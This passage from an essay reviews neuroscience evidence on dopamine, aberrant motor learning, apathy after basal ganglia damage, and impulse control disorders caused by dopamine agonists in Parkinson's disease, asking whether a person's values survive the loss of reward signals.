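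In another of Mason and colleagues' experiments, a press earned food only if the rat had waited 15 seconds since its last press. Pimozide did not reduce pressing over three sessions, although removing the food did. This counts against a large loss of reward and suggests that the drug mainly interferes with rapid, repeated responding. Mason and colleagues proposed that pimozide either makes it harder to start a response or gradually makes repeated movement unpleasant. If the second explanation is right, the drugged rat learns that the movement is unpleasant, even if it learns nothing bad about the food.

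The two sides also got opposite results from similar tests. Animals that sometimes find no food at the end of a runway keep running longer, once the food stops for good, than animals that always found it. Mason and colleagues gave rats food on every trial but pimozide on half of them, and these rats gave up as quickly as rats that had always been fed without the drug. Ettenberg and Camp gave rats haloperidol on 10 of 30 training days, and these rats persisted as if they had found no food on those days. The studies differed in the drug, the proportion of drugged days and the number of daily trials, so it is not clear which difference mattered.

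By 2008 Wise no longer based the hypothesis on felt pleasure, and pointed out that the formal statement of 1982 had said only that pleasure "normally" accompanies the motivation that dopamine supports. Wise still claimed that dopamine blockers make rewards less able to establish and maintain behavior, but accepted that dopamine is not essential to food's rewarding effect, since mice without it can learn a maze when given caffeine. The revised hypothesis is compatible with normal taste reactions in rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine.

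### Responses that fade slowly

Drugs wear off within hours or days, so they can't show how a learned response holds up during a long shortage of dopamine. In *Dopamine dependency for acquisition and performance of Pavlovian conditioned response*, Darvas, Wunsch and colleagues (2014) studied mice with only about 5 percent of the normal dopamine in the striatum. When a cue signals food, normal mice soon learn to approach, mostly by going to where the food arrives. The depleted mice learned this very poorly unless they received L-dopa. Once the mice had learned it on L-dopa, Darvas and colleagues stopped the drug and continued the sessions. To their surprise, the response faded only gradually.

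The mice approached less and less over the sessions without L-dopa, which fits a biased error signal best. If they had merely become too weak or unmotivated to act, they should have stopped in the first session. Their estimate of the cue's value should not have changed if there had been no error signal. However, the remaining 5 percent of dopamine may have supported the response for a while, or some benefit of L-dopa may have outlasted the drug. Keeping a group of trained mice in their cages without L-dopa for the same number of days would help to distinguish these explanations. If they also lost the response, the cause would be time without L-dopa rather than the experience of eating with too little dopamine.

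Practice can make behavior depend less on dopamine. Wise notes that untrained rats on a dopamine blocker do not learn to press a lever normally, whereas well-trained rats on a similar drug start pressing as usual, and attributes this to habit. Well-trained rats that have just eaten their fill also press for food in the first test, but press less each time the test is repeated. Habit therefore seems to protect the start of an action for a time, but not its continuation. It also does not help when dopamine is almost entirely gone, because such animals hardly move unless stressed or stimulated.

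Training can also change where in the brain a response needs dopamine. Darvas and colleagues used a virus to restore dopamine production to one part of the striatum in dopamine-deficient mice. Mice with dopamine only in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, learned the approach response. Mice with dopamine only in the dorsal striatum did so only after the experimenters trained them to earn rewards by interacting with the cue.

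### Practice that makes a skill worse

A balancing task gives clearer evidence that an animal can actively unlearn something while its dopamine is impaired. In *A Role for Dopamine-Mediated Learning in the Pathophysiology and Treatment of Parkinson’s*, Beeler, Frank and colleagues (2012) put mice on a rod that sped up from 4 to 40 revolutions per minute over five minutes, and timed how long they stayed on. Each mouse had five trials a day.

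Dopamine acts on the striatum through two main types of receptor. It excites neurons with D1 receptors, which form a "go" pathway that promotes movement, and quiets neurons with D2 receptors, which form a "no-go" pathway that restrains it. Beeler and colleagues blocked both receptors in seven mice and trained them on the rod for five days. The mice performed badly and did not improve. After a three-day break without the drugs, they still performed badly and improved only gradually over the next ten days, whereas mice new to the rod reached their best level in one or two days.

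Other mice that received the drugs on the same schedule but stayed in their home cages later learned the rod task normally, so the drugs alone did not cause the damage. The damage was also confined to the task the mice had practiced. Another group that had practiced on the drugs did as well as untrained mice on a treadmill and moved about an open arena at least as much. Beeler and colleagues call this task-specific damage aberrant learning.

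If the error signal had been absent, the mice would have learned nothing during the drugged days and started afterward as beginners. They did worse than beginners, so they must have learned something that they then had to unlearn.

Beeler and colleagues also gave the drugs to mice that had already mastered the rod, and blocked the two receptors separately:

| Drug given to trained mice | Performance on the drug | Performance after the drug |
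|---|---|---|
| D1 and D2 blockers | Drops at once, then declines further over the first sessions | Returns gradually |
| D1 blocker | Drops at once, then stays level | Returns at once |
| D2 blocker | Drops at once, then keeps declining | Starts low and returns gradually |
| D2 blocker and theophylline | Drops at once, then stays level | Returns at once |

The D1 blocker produced the pattern expected from weakened action. The mice could not use their skill while the drug lasted, but they kept it. The D2 blocker produced both this pattern and the one expected from a biased error signal. Beeler and colleagues propose that blocking D2 receptors makes the no-go neurons overactive, and that connections onto active neurons tend to strengthen. In their computer model, a correct step on the rod then has the effect a mistake normally has, as if dopamine had dipped. In slices of mouse brain, a D2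 blocker did strengthen the signals that no-go neurons receive from the cortex.

Theophylline, a medicine related to caffeine, did not help the mice stay on the rod while they were on the D2 blocker, but it protected the skill, which was intact once both drugs were gone. Theophylline blocks adenosine receptors, which help to strengthen connections onto the no-go neurons. When mice had already practiced on dopamine blockers, most doses of theophylline during the recovery period slowed their recovery, presumably because they had to change the same connections to undo what they had wrongly learned. Caffeine acts on the same receptors, so it may have protected the dopamine-deficient mice in Palmiter's experiments from aberrant learning while it got them moving.

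Mice with 3, 6 or 12 days of practice before the D2 blocker declined and recovered similarly, so longer training did not appear to protect the skill. This suggests a limit to how much habit can protect a skill, but each group had only six mice, so a modest benefit could have been missed. In the first comparison of the two blockers on established skills, recovery was slower after the D2 blocker, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was clearer when Beeler and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger groups and longer training.

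### The original memory under the inhibition

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, whereas these drugs block receptors for a few hours. *Learning critically drives parkinsonian motor deficits through imbalanced striatal pathway recruitment* (Cheung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) therefore used two motor tasks to test mice that had lost dopamine. Mice that performed a task gradually became worse at it, but those that spent the same period in their home cages were relatively unimpaired when they later tried it.

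Repeated dopamine replacement improved performance immediately while the treatment was active, and also produced a slower improvement that persisted after it stopped. Both the decline and the lasting improvement were specific to the task the mice had practiced. If the mice had only grown weaker or less motivated, they should have become worse at the other task too. The receptor results are less clear-cut than Beeler's, because activating either D1 or D2 receptors was enough to prevent the decline. Activating D1 receptors also produced a strong immediate improvement that gradually became lasting.

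A skill that has disappeared from behavior may still be in the brain. Wen (2024) tested this in a University of Chicago dissertation, *Opposing Motor Memories in the Direct and Indirect Pathways*, using mutant mice that lack the dopamine pathway from the substantia nigra to the striatum. One group learned to stay on a rod while on L-dopa, then practiced without it until their performance collapsed. A comparison group practiced only without L-dopa and by then performed equally poorly. When Wen gave both groups L-dopa again, the mice that had first learned the skill on the drug stayed on the rod significantly longer.

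Wen then tested 5, 10 and 15 days of the harmful practice. The mice recovered to a similar level each time, with no sign that more of it gradually erased the original learning. However, with six or seven mice in a group, the experiment would not have detected a slight loss.

A single value estimate $V$ can't represent this result, because two mice with the same low estimate would then recover in the same way. The mouse must store at least two quantities, one that favors the action and one that opposes it. If normal practice stores 10 in favor of stepping and bad practice later stores 9 against it, the net drive to step is only 1, but the 10 is still stored and can drive stepping again when dopamine returns. Wen found genetic evidence for separate stores. Deleting a gene that supports memory formation affected normal learning when the deletion was in neurons with D1 receptors, and inhibitory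 learning when it was in neurons with D2 receptors.

Wen compares aberrant learning to extinction, in which an opposing memory also seems to mask the old one. But the inhibition in Wen's mice was easier to remove than the skill. Mice that practiced first without L-dopa and then with it kept their improved performance after Wen withdrew the drug. If the earlier inhibition had remained intact, their performance should have dropped sharply.

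These results support part of the database reply. The mice formed the surviving memory while dopamine was available, as we would expect of a stored copy. But the copy did not need a working reward signal to maintain it, and it apparently withstood two weeks of contrary experience. If values are stored in a similar way, how long they last is an even weaker test of the database reply. A value may also still be stored after it has disappeared from someone's behavior.

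### The long-lasting response to levodopa

Levodopa improves movement in patients with Parkinson's disease in two ways. The short-duration response lasts while the drug is in the body. The long-duration response builds up over repeated doses, and patients keep some of this benefit between doses and for a time after they stop treatment. Replacing missing dopamine explains the short-duration response but not the long-duration one.

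Beeler and colleagues propose that the long-duration response occurs because levodopa undoes aberrant learning. In their account, the drug lets patients learn normally from their daily movements again, and the corrected connections remain after it has gone. These connections deteriorate once the patient has moved about for long enough without the drug. Cheung and colleagues' mice showed the lasting, task-specific improvement that this explanation predicts, and Wen's mice also kept their gains after levodopa was withdrawn.

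If the explanation is correct, the timing of physiotherapy matters. Practicing walking during an OFF phase, when the drug's effect has faded, could train the patient's brain to inhibit walking, while the same exercises during an ON phase would rebuild the skill. Clinicians could test this by comparing the two schedules at the same dose and amount of exercise. Practice during OFF phases may still have other benefits, such as fitness, that tests of mice on a rod don't measure.

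The mechanism is less certain than the behavior. The review *Erasing “bad memories”* (2025) reports that correcting a fault in the no-go pathway's ability to weaken its connections helped mice with dopamine damage. But such studies don't establish whether the treatment improved learning or just performance. Much of the evidence for aberrant learning comes from overlapping teams connected with the University of Chicago, so replication elsewhere would be valuable.

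### From movements to values

These experiments tested animals on pressing, running, approaching food or balancing, so extending the results to what a person cares about is an inference. It is weakest for the mice balancing on a rod. They received no food for staying on, so the faulty signal may have been one that teaches movements rather than a reward signal, like the value-free signal in Greenstreet and colleagues' experiments. Wen also observed that mice on dopamine blockers stood immobile on the rod, and that they continued to do so after the drugs had gone. Mice that have learned to freeze may still be as averse to falling as before.

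The food experiments come closer to measuring preference, but pressing for food shows what an animal will work for, which can change while its liking for the food stays the same. Gallistel's rats gave up one way of getting brain stimulation and then eagerly tried another. Similarly, after many exhausting calls during OFF phases, a person could learn to avoid phoning a friend without caring about the friend any less.

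Beeler and colleagues suggest that aberrant learning in other parts of the striatum may contribute to the cognitive problems of Parkinson's disease. To test whether it also affects preferences, researchers could ask patients to choose two hobbies they value equally, then practice one only during ON phases and the other only during OFF phases. After some weeks, during an ON phase, the patients would rate how much each hobby matters to them and choose how to spend a free hour. If they avoided the hobby from the OFF phases but still rated both as equally important, they would have learned to hold back from doing it. If their ratings of that hobby also fell and stayed low, the faulty signal might have changed the value itself.

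## Apathy, Parkinson's disease and the step from caring to acting

Someone can rate a hobby as important and still never begin it. Apathy is the medical term for a marked loss of self-started, goal-directed activity, and it often follows damage to the basal ganglia. An apathetic person may have stopped caring, or may care as much as ever but be unable to act.

### Choosing between better food and less work

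John Salamone and colleagues studied the step from wanting food to working for it. Their rats could press a lever for pellets they preferred, or eat ordinary chow that lay in the cage. Healthy rats mostly pressed the lever. Rats that had lost dopamine in the nucleus accumbens pressed less and ate more chow instead, so they were still hungry. (Rats that have eaten beforehand cut down on both.)

In the T-shaped maze, depleted rats come to prefer one easily reached pellet to four behind a barrier. Two variations on that experiment narrow down the reason. With no barrier in the maze, the depleted rats went to the four pellets, so they still preferred more food to less. They could also still climb, because they went over the barrier when the other arm was empty.

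A stronger aversion to effort would explain all of this. Suppose four pellets are worth 4 to a rat, one pellet is worth 1, and the effort of climbing subtracts 1.8. A healthy rat gains $4 - 1.8 = 2.2$ by climbing, which beats the single pellet. If losing dopamine doubles the subtraction to 3.6, climbing gains only 0.4, so the rat takes the single pellet. If the other arm is empty, the rat still climbs, because 0.4 is better than nothing.

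However, Niv and colleagues' explanation, in which the rats come to value the food half as much, predicts the same choices. Climbing would then gain $2 - 1.8 = 0.2$, against 0.5 for the single pellet and 0 for an empty arm. These gains are all half those in the previous calculation, so their order is the same. Choices between food and effort therefore can't show whether the rats value food less or mind effort more. Rats with almost no dopamine still react to the taste of sugar as healthy rats do, which is some evidence that they mind effort more, although they could also want the food less while enjoying it just as much.

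### People who do nothing unless prompted

In the early 1980s, the neurologist Dominique Laplane and his group in Paris described a patient who had become almost completely inactive after a wasp sting damaged his brain. His muscles were not weak and his intellect was intact. He said his mind was empty, with no thoughts coming to him spontaneously, and this did not distress him. A second patient developed the same condition after carbon monoxide poisoning. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later reported eight people who were inert but whose intellect was preserved. All eight had damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, particularly to the globus pallidus, which carries much of the output of the striatum.

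Laplane called the problem a loss of self-activation, and later researchers call it auto-activation deficit. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) retells the case of a 19-year-old woman in Corsica whose parents left her on a bench in the village square one morning to rest before walking home. They found her in the same place after sunset. On another day she was badly sunburned at the beach because she did not move as her umbrella's shadow shifted. Yet patients like her usually perform a task correctly when someone asks them to, and stop when the prompting stops. Habib adds that prompting fails in some cases.

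The inertia is more than the slowness of Parkinson's disease. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (1994) analyzed 240 published cases of damage to the caudate, putamen and globus pallidus and found parkinsonism in only 6 percent. By contrast, Habib cites a series of 25 people with caudate strokes, 15 of whom had lost spontaneous activity.

Habib's first two patients had tiny strokes in the caudate on both sides of the brain. One was a 64-year-old retired police officer who, within a few weeks, stopped making plans and showed no sign of wanting anything. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating. When he was given food, he seemed equally satisfied with dishes he used to like and dishes he used to dislike.

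Effort can't easily explain that last change, since eating a dish takes the same work whether or not a person likes it. The officer may have lost his preferences. If so, he lost them faster than the database reply would suggest, because stored copies should have lasted for a while unless the strokes damaged them or the brain's access to them. But he could have accepted whatever was served and still preferred some dishes to others. Putting two dishes in front of him and asking him to take one would have been a better test.

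The other patient was a 60-year-old university professor. Before his strokes, he started work at three in the morning, and he also gardened, read and enjoyed fine food. Afterward, he would sit opposite the neurologist in silence until he was asked a question. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always said he had been thinking of nothing. He showed no sign of depression, and his condition did not change in more than seven years. He ate on principle, and he still taught occasionally and went to board meetings, but he said that he did things "just because I ought to, without any liking or enthusiasm."

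The professor's sense of what he ought to do apparently went on guiding some of his actions for years without any pleasure he could report, which is more than most theories of value as reward would predict. Still, he described his teaching as a routine, and people kept expecting things of him, so habit and social pressure may explain much of his behavior. He also formed his idea of a professor's duties long before the strokes, so the database reply remains possible.

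### Squeezing for money

Healthy people work harder when more is at stake. In *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions*, 29 participants squeezed a grip harder for larger sums, whether they stood to gain or lose the money. *How the brain translates money into force* (2007) found that people squeezed harder for a larger sum even when they could not report how much money was on offer.

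Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, used a handgrip device to find out where this process breaks down in auto-activation deficit. They compared 13 patients who had damage to the striatum and globus pallidus on both sides with 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. In one task, the experimenters told participants how hard to squeeze. In the other, participants could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so reflects emotional arousal.

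The patients with auto-activation deficit adjusted their force to instructions as well as the Parkinson's patients did, so they were not too weak to squeeze and could vary their force. Their skin also responded to the money much as the other group's did, so their bodies registered it. But unlike the Parkinson's patients, they did not adjust their force to the amount at stake.

It is less clear whether the money mattered to them. People can sweat or have a racing heart over something they don't care about, and with 13 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference in skin response. Many patients with this syndrome also report having no desires at all. They may be right, in which case the skin response is a leftover reaction to money they don't want, or they may still value things without knowing it. The subliminal experiment makes the second possibility a little more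 plausible, because it shows that healthy people can weigh a reward they can't describe.

Researchers disagree about what the damage does. Laplane thought the basal ganglia help activate the frontal cortex in general, and brain scans of seven of the eight patients showed reduced metabolism in the prefrontal cortex. Habib argues instead that the damage breaks a circuit that turns emotion into action. This circuit runs from the frontal cortex through the striatum and globus pallidus to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and back. Habib cites a traveling salesman with two small strokes in the thalamus who became indifferent to visitors, gifts and his own business. His memory and reasoning gradually recovered over a year, but his inertia persisted.

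Schmidt and colleagues' results fit Habib's account better. Their patients responded emotionally to money and could produce the force, so the failure seems to lie in the connection between emotion and action. Laplane could have answered that an instruction briefly activates the frontal cortex and that money on a screen does not. Dundon, Rizor and colleagues (2026) looked for the connection in healthy brains. *Incentive valence differentially engages open- and closed-loop basal ganglia circuits during movement* describes a circuit through the lower putamen that links emotional and motor areas and operates alongside the usual movement circuit in the upper putamen.

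Depressed people can fail the same test, possibly for a different reason. In *Why Don't You Try Harder?*, they did not squeeze harder for more money either, but they felt as if they had. Emotional arousal, pleasant or unpleasant, did make them squeeze harder. So failing to squeeze harder for more money does not by itself show that a person has damage to the basal ganglia.

### A patient whose response to reward returned

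A dopamine drug can sometimes repair this step. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man who had strokes in the globus pallidus on both sides. He recovered physically within days, but he had been outgoing before the strokes and now sat at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He lost his job and did not apply for unemployment benefit. He had been a keen music listener, but after moving apartments he never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered." He knew he had changed but seemed little concerned. He was not depressed, and a scan showed a good supply of dopamine to his striatum.

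Adam and colleagues measured how reward affected his eye movements, which need almost no effort. In one task he had to look at a target as soon as it appeared on the left or right, and quick looks to one side earned money. The rewarded side changed every 10 to 14 trials. These were the average reaction times in milliseconds:

| | Rewarded side | Unrewarded side |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 206 | 219 |
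| KD before treatment | 235 | 236 |
| KD one hour after his first dose of L-dopa | 211 | 238 |
| KD after 12 weeks on L-dopa | 206 | 242 |
| KD on ropinirole, which activates dopamine receptors directly | 183 | 208 |

After four weeks without medication between the L-dopa and the ropinirole, KD's eye movements to the rewarded side were no longer significantly faster than those to the unrewarded side. Practice might have made all his eye movements faster, but it can't explain this pattern, because his movements to the unrewarded side did not speed up on L-dopa and the advantage of the rewarded side came and went with the drugs.

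In the other task, a light turned from red to amber to green, and KD had to look at a target once it was green. The reward in pence fell steeply with the delay $t$ in milliseconds after the green light:

$$R = 150\,e^{-t/100}$$

An eye movement made 50 milliseconds after the light turned green earned about 91 pence, and one made at 250 milliseconds earned about 12. Because people take about 200 milliseconds to react, anyone who waited for green could earn at most about 20 pence. To earn more, a participant had to anticipate the light and risk a 10-pence fine for moving too soon. Healthy people made 42 percent of their eye movements early, while KD made only 8 percent early and showed no sign of learning to make more.

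An hour after his first dose of L-dopa, KD's early responses rose from 14 percent in the first hundred trials to 43 percent in the last hundred. His average winnings rose from 14 pence per trial before treatment to 23 pence after 24 weeks on the drug. They fell to just under 14 pence off medication, then rose to 27 pence on ropinirole, matching the best healthy participant. The same dose of L-dopa had no significant effect on 12 healthy people who did not know whether they were taking the drug or a placebo.

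On ropinirole, KD also talked more spontaneously in daily life, took more interest in events and got a job. His apathy score dropped from 8 out of 12 to 4, which is in the normal range. These changes are weaker evidence than the change in his eye movements, because KD and his doctors knew what he was taking and he may have been recovering anyway. Hope is less likely to explain why his eye movements to one side of a screen shortened by a fortieth of a second.

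KD began responding to the rewarded side within 40 trials of the first dose, about as fast as expected if the drug had restored his drive to act on a value he already had. The traffic-light task looked more like learning, because his early responses increased during the session. But most of that gain disappeared when he stopped the drug, unlike L-dopa's lasting benefit for movement, so he still needed the drug to use whatever he had learned.

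L-dopa does not work for everyone with this syndrome. A 26-year-old kitchen aide whose basal ganglia were damaged during a heroin overdose took up to 750 milligrams a day without any change. He improved later without it, and three years after the overdose he was choosing movies to watch and going shopping regularly. A drug helped KD recover, but so far there are few similar patients to compare him with.

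### Apathy in Parkinson's disease

Apathy is far more common in Parkinson's disease than after strokes of this kind. Estimates range from 17 to 70 percent of patients, mostly because doctors have no agreed criteria and use different scales. Atkins, Friel and colleagues put the figure at about half in *A qualitative examination of apathy and physical activity in Huntington’s and Parkinson’s* (2022).

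In Schmidt's experiment, 21 unmedicated Parkinson's patients and 26 healthy people squeezed a grip for different sums of money. The patients used less force than the healthy people, especially when the sum was small. They still adjusted their force to the money, so the link between reward and effort had survived the loss of dopamine. The loss seems instead to have made effort count for more against the reward, which would reduce force most when the sum is small. If the effort of a squeeze counts as 2 instead of 1, a reward worth 1.5 is no longer worth the trouble, but a reward worth 10 still is.

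Dopamine medication seems to make people with Parkinson's more willing to exert effort for rewards. In 2015 Trevor Chong and colleagues tested patients on and off their usual dopamine drugs, and found that they accepted more effort for a given reward when they were on them. For the smallest reward, though, patients accepted less effort than healthy people did, with or without medication. In *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy in Parkinson's*, Muhammed, Manohar and colleagues used eye measurements to link patients' weaker response to reward with their apathy, and found that dopamine changed how strongly patients responded.

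These drugs raise dopamine for hours, so the timing of its release may not matter. One view is that each brief burst sets the speed and force of the movement under way. The other is that the brain only needs enough dopamine in the background, as in the model where a lower background level lengthens every delay. In a direct test reported in 2025, Nicolas Tritsch's group at McGill University used light to switch dopamine neurons briefly on or off while mice pressed a weighted lever. This did not change how vigorously the mice pressed. L-dopa appeared to help mice that were short of dopamine by raising the background level.

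That would explain why a pill can help even though it can't reproduce bursts that last a fraction of a second. But the experiment concerns presses that a mouse has already begun. Bursts may still matter for starting an action, which is usually the harder part for an apathetic patient. There is evidence that a burst at a cue strengthens the response on that same trial.

### What patients say

Many people with Parkinson's disease say they still want to do the things they don't do. For *Experiences of apathy in people with Parkinson's disease*, Simpson, McMillan and colleagues (2015) interviewed seven patients whom others had described as apathetic. One of them said, "I hate at the end of the day if I've achieved nothing." Someone who had stopped valuing achievement would have no reason to hate an idle day, so the remark shows that a person can keep a value, and the feelings that go with it,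 while losing much of the ability to act on it. It can't show that a value survives without reward signals, because hating an idle day is itself a negative reward signal.

Simpson and colleagues question whether apathy is always a direct effect of the disease. Some of their participants had lost motivation for jobs they could no longer do properly, and relatives' remarks about laziness affected how they saw their own inactivity. A man who gives up carpentry because his hands shake may be making a reasonable choice. His sense that he can no longer do the work well resembles the low sense of control that depressed people report, and raising dopamine would not necessarily change it.

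Atkins and colleagues interviewed ten people with Parkinson's disease and ten with Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that destroys cells in the striatum. People in both groups named activities they believed would be good for them but described being unable to start. Routines and other people helped. One woman with Huntington's disease felt sad sitting in front of the television, but when a friend texted her, she thought it was a good day to go out. Some people with Huntington's disease also struggled to name anything they wanted to do. One man, who reported no hobbies, said he didn't really care about new things.

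A participant with Parkinson's disease described apathy as everyday activities becoming "difficult, tiring, emotionally more difficult, and harder." That is close to how people would feel if effort deterred them more. Patients at a clinic in Calgary gave similar accounts. One had to plan, step by step, things that used to come naturally. Another was puzzled that she felt disengaged, because nothing in her life was horrible.

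These accounts differ sharply from those of Habib's professor, who for seven years complained of nothing, and KD, who seemed not to mind. Part of the difference comes from who agrees to be interviewed. Talking to a researcher for an hour takes initiative, so the most apathetic patients are probably missing. Clinicians in Calgary noted that people with severe apathy are disengaged even when describing their own day. The interviews show that some apathetic people still care, but we can't tell from them how many do.

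### The encephalitis lethargica awakenings

Encephalitis lethargica, a brain inflammation that spread around the world during and after the First World War, left some survivors almost motionless for decades. According to Habib, the French psychiatrist Paul Guiraud based his idea that the brain has a separate system for drive partly on such patients. In 1969 the neurologist Oliver Sacks began giving L-dopa to survivors at a hospital in New York. He told their stories in his book *Awakenings* (1973).

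Many of them soon moved and spoke freely. A woman whom Sacks calls Rose R. had fallen ill in 1926. On L-dopa she sang the songs of that time and talked about its celebrities as if they were still in the news, though she knew what year it was. Leonard L. had kept reading throughout his illness and could spell out messages on a board. The drug enabled him to type a long autobiography. For most patients the benefit did not last, or came with agitation and tics.

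If Sacks's account is right, Rose's tastes outlasted four decades of illness. They could still have been a stored copy, because a stored copy fades only with experience and Rose had very little in those years. Her tastes came back with no sign of having developed since 1926, as a stored copy would. She also had not lost all her dopamine. If she had, L-dopa would have had few surviving neurons to work through.

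Sacks's case histories, including his account of Rose's songs, are too weak as evidence to decide a theory of values. Doctors elsewhere also saw L-dopa rouse such patients, so that effect is well established. But the evidence about which interests returned, and in what form, comes largely from Sacks's own narratives, with no comparison group and no measurements of what patients cared about beforehand. In 2025 Rachel Aviv reported in *The New Yorker* that Sacks had privately admitted to inventing details in some of his published case histories.

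### Which signs of a value survive

The three measures of what someone values come apart differently in each of these cases:

| Case | Says | Chooses when it is easy | Works for unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats without dopamine in the accumbens | Not applicable | The better food, as before | Much less if the food takes effort |
| Retired police officer | No wishes | No apparent food preferences | Almost nothing |
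| Professor | That he ought to do things, without liking them | Unclear | Little beyond routine |
| KD before treatment | That he can't be bothered | Unclear | Little, even for music |
| Interviewed Parkinson's patients | Often that they want to do more | Some go along when others prompt them | Less than they want |
| Leonard L. before L-dopa, in Sacks's account | That he cares about books | Reading | Little that his body allowed |

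A decline in unprompted work appears in every row of the table, so it is the least reliable sign that a person has lost a value. The police officer is the only person in the table for whom all three signs seem to have failed, and he is the most likely to have actually lost his values.

Carefully chosen prompts could separate such cases. A patient with auto-activation deficit who squeezes a grip on request shows that he can follow an instruction, but he might just as readily follow an instruction to do something he used to hate. Suppose instead that a friend invites a patient who loved music to a concert one week and a boxing match the next, with equal enthusiasm and the offer of a lift each time. If he goes to the concert and declines the boxing, he still has a preference, even if he spends most evenings doing nothing. If he goes to both or neither, with equal indifference, he may no longer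 love music.

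## Deep brain stimulation and dopamine drugs

If reward signals determine what people value, driving those signals artificially should change people's values. Some medical treatments come close to doing this. Many people with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine at its receptors. Surgeons also implant electrodes in or near reward circuits to treat Parkinson's disease, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression. Doctors can stop the drug or switch off the current and see whether a change in the same person disappears. It also matters whether the person endorses the change, and whether it affects long-held commitments or only urges and energy.

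### Gambling, buying, eating and sex

*Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (2019) describes Ms. A, a conscientious woman who allowed herself $40 on occasional trips to a casino. A few months after she began taking the dopamine agonist pramipexole, she started going more often, staying longer and spending more. She asked her neurologist whether the drug could be responsible, and the neurologist said it could not. Over the next two years, as her dose rose, she gambled away $1 million, took money from the family business and gained 40 pounds from junk food. She knew she was doing harm but couldn't stop. When her neurologist told her to give up pramipexole, the urges disappeared within two weeks. Similar behavior returned when she briefly tried ropinirole, another agonist.

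Doctors call such problems impulse control disorders. The DOMINION study interviewed 3,090 people in the United States and Canada who were taking medication for Parkinson's disease. It found compulsive buying in 5.7 percent, problem gambling in 5.0 percent, binge eating in 4.3 percent and compulsive sexual behavior in 3.5 percent.

Newer studies used other methods. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson’s Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) reports that Jean-Christophe Corvol's group in Paris followed 411 patients for an average of about three years. For *Impulse control disorders and use of dopamine agonists in early onset Parkinson’s* (2024), Turcano, Jacobson and colleagues searched Mayo Clinic records for patients whose symptoms began by age 50. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control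 disorders*, used a questionnaire and included a comparison group without Parkinson's.

| Study | People and method | Share with an impulse control disorder |
|---|---|---|
| DOMINION | 3,090 medicated patients, one interview | 13.6% (17.1% of those on agonists, 6.9% of the others) |
| Corvol's group | 306 patients free of these disorders at the start | 46% within five years (52% of those who ever took agonists, 12% of the others) |
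| Turcano and colleagues | 415 agonist users, clinic records | 14.5% |
| Spanish study | 613 patients and 179 people without the disease, questionnaire | 12.7% of patients, 1.6% of the others |

The French figure is the highest because it estimates how many people develop a disorder over five years, while DOMINION counted those who had one when interviewed. Clinic records also miss cases. In *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson’s disease*, Wolfschlag, Cedergren Weber and colleagues (2025) report that only about half of the affected patients they surveyed in southern Sweden had told their clinic about the disorder.

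Age may explain part of the gap between agonist users and other patients, because younger patients are more likely both to receive agonists and to develop these disorders. But the disease alone doesn't seem to cause the disorders, since two studies found that untreated patients had no more symptoms of them than healthy people. Mayo Clinic doctors reduced the agonist in 40 of the 60 affected patients, and all 40 improved or recovered, which also points to the drugs. Recovery can be slow, though. In the French cohort, about half of the 30 affected patients who stopped taking agonists still had a disorder a year later.

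### How extra wanting can produce a compulsion

Because Parkinson's disease spares much of the dopamine supply to the nucleus accumbens, a dose high enough to restore movement may overstimulate the accumbens and increase wanting. Common dopamine agonists also act strongly on D3 receptors, which are concentrated in and around the accumbens. Scans of patients with a gambling problem showed increased activity in that region when they saw gambling pictures.

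Extra wanting would make a casino or a bag of chips harder to resist without making it more enjoyable. That matches Ms. A's eating, since she felt driven to eat but no longer enjoyed even her favorite dishes. It matches her gambling less well, because she felt euphoric at the slot machines.

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system overreact to drug cues for months or years, again without any increase in liking. They describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for saline. The users said both buttons delivered a placebo and insisted they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An observer who inferred their values from their choices would have concluded that they had a preference they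 denied having.

Agonists may also distort learning. Untreated Parkinson's patients tend to learn poorly from rewards and normally from punishments, and agonists reverse this pattern. Suppose a slot machine costs 1 to play and pays out 9 one time in ten. The player gains 8 with a probability of 0.1 and loses 1 with a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.1. If the learning rate is 0.15 for good surprises and 0.05 for bad ones, the value estimate $V$ settles where the upward and downward adjustments balance:

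$$0.1 \times 0.15 \times (8 - V) = 0.9 \times 0.05 \times (V + 1)$$

This gives $V = 1.25$, so the player learns that a losing machine is worth playing. Unequal learning rates distort only the estimates of uncertain rewards, so they explain gambling better than overeating.

The two explanations predict different recoveries. Extra wanting should fade as the drug leaves the body, as Ms. A's urges did. An inflated estimate of gambling's value should outlast the drug until the person gambles again and learns normally from the losses. Such a lasting estimate could help explain the slow recoveries in the French cohort, but a dopamine system that stayed oversensitive would also produce them.

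*Dopamine and reward hypersensitivity in Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorder* offers some evidence of a lasting difference in sensitivity to reward. When patients could win money, their pupils widened more if they had a history of these disorders, both on medication and after a night without it. However, one night may be too short to clear a dopamine agonist's effects, and these patients may have been unusually sensitive to reward before they took any drug. In *Unlucky punches*, Theis, Probst and colleagues (2021) argue that some patients are vulnerable in this way, since most patients on these drugs never develop an impulse control disorder.

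Most patients with impulse control disorders in the pupil study also reported apathy, as did more than half of those in the Swedish survey. The drugs can therefore strengthen a few urges without restoring general drive, which suggests that they don't simply strengthen all of a person's values together.

### Whether the urges belong to the person

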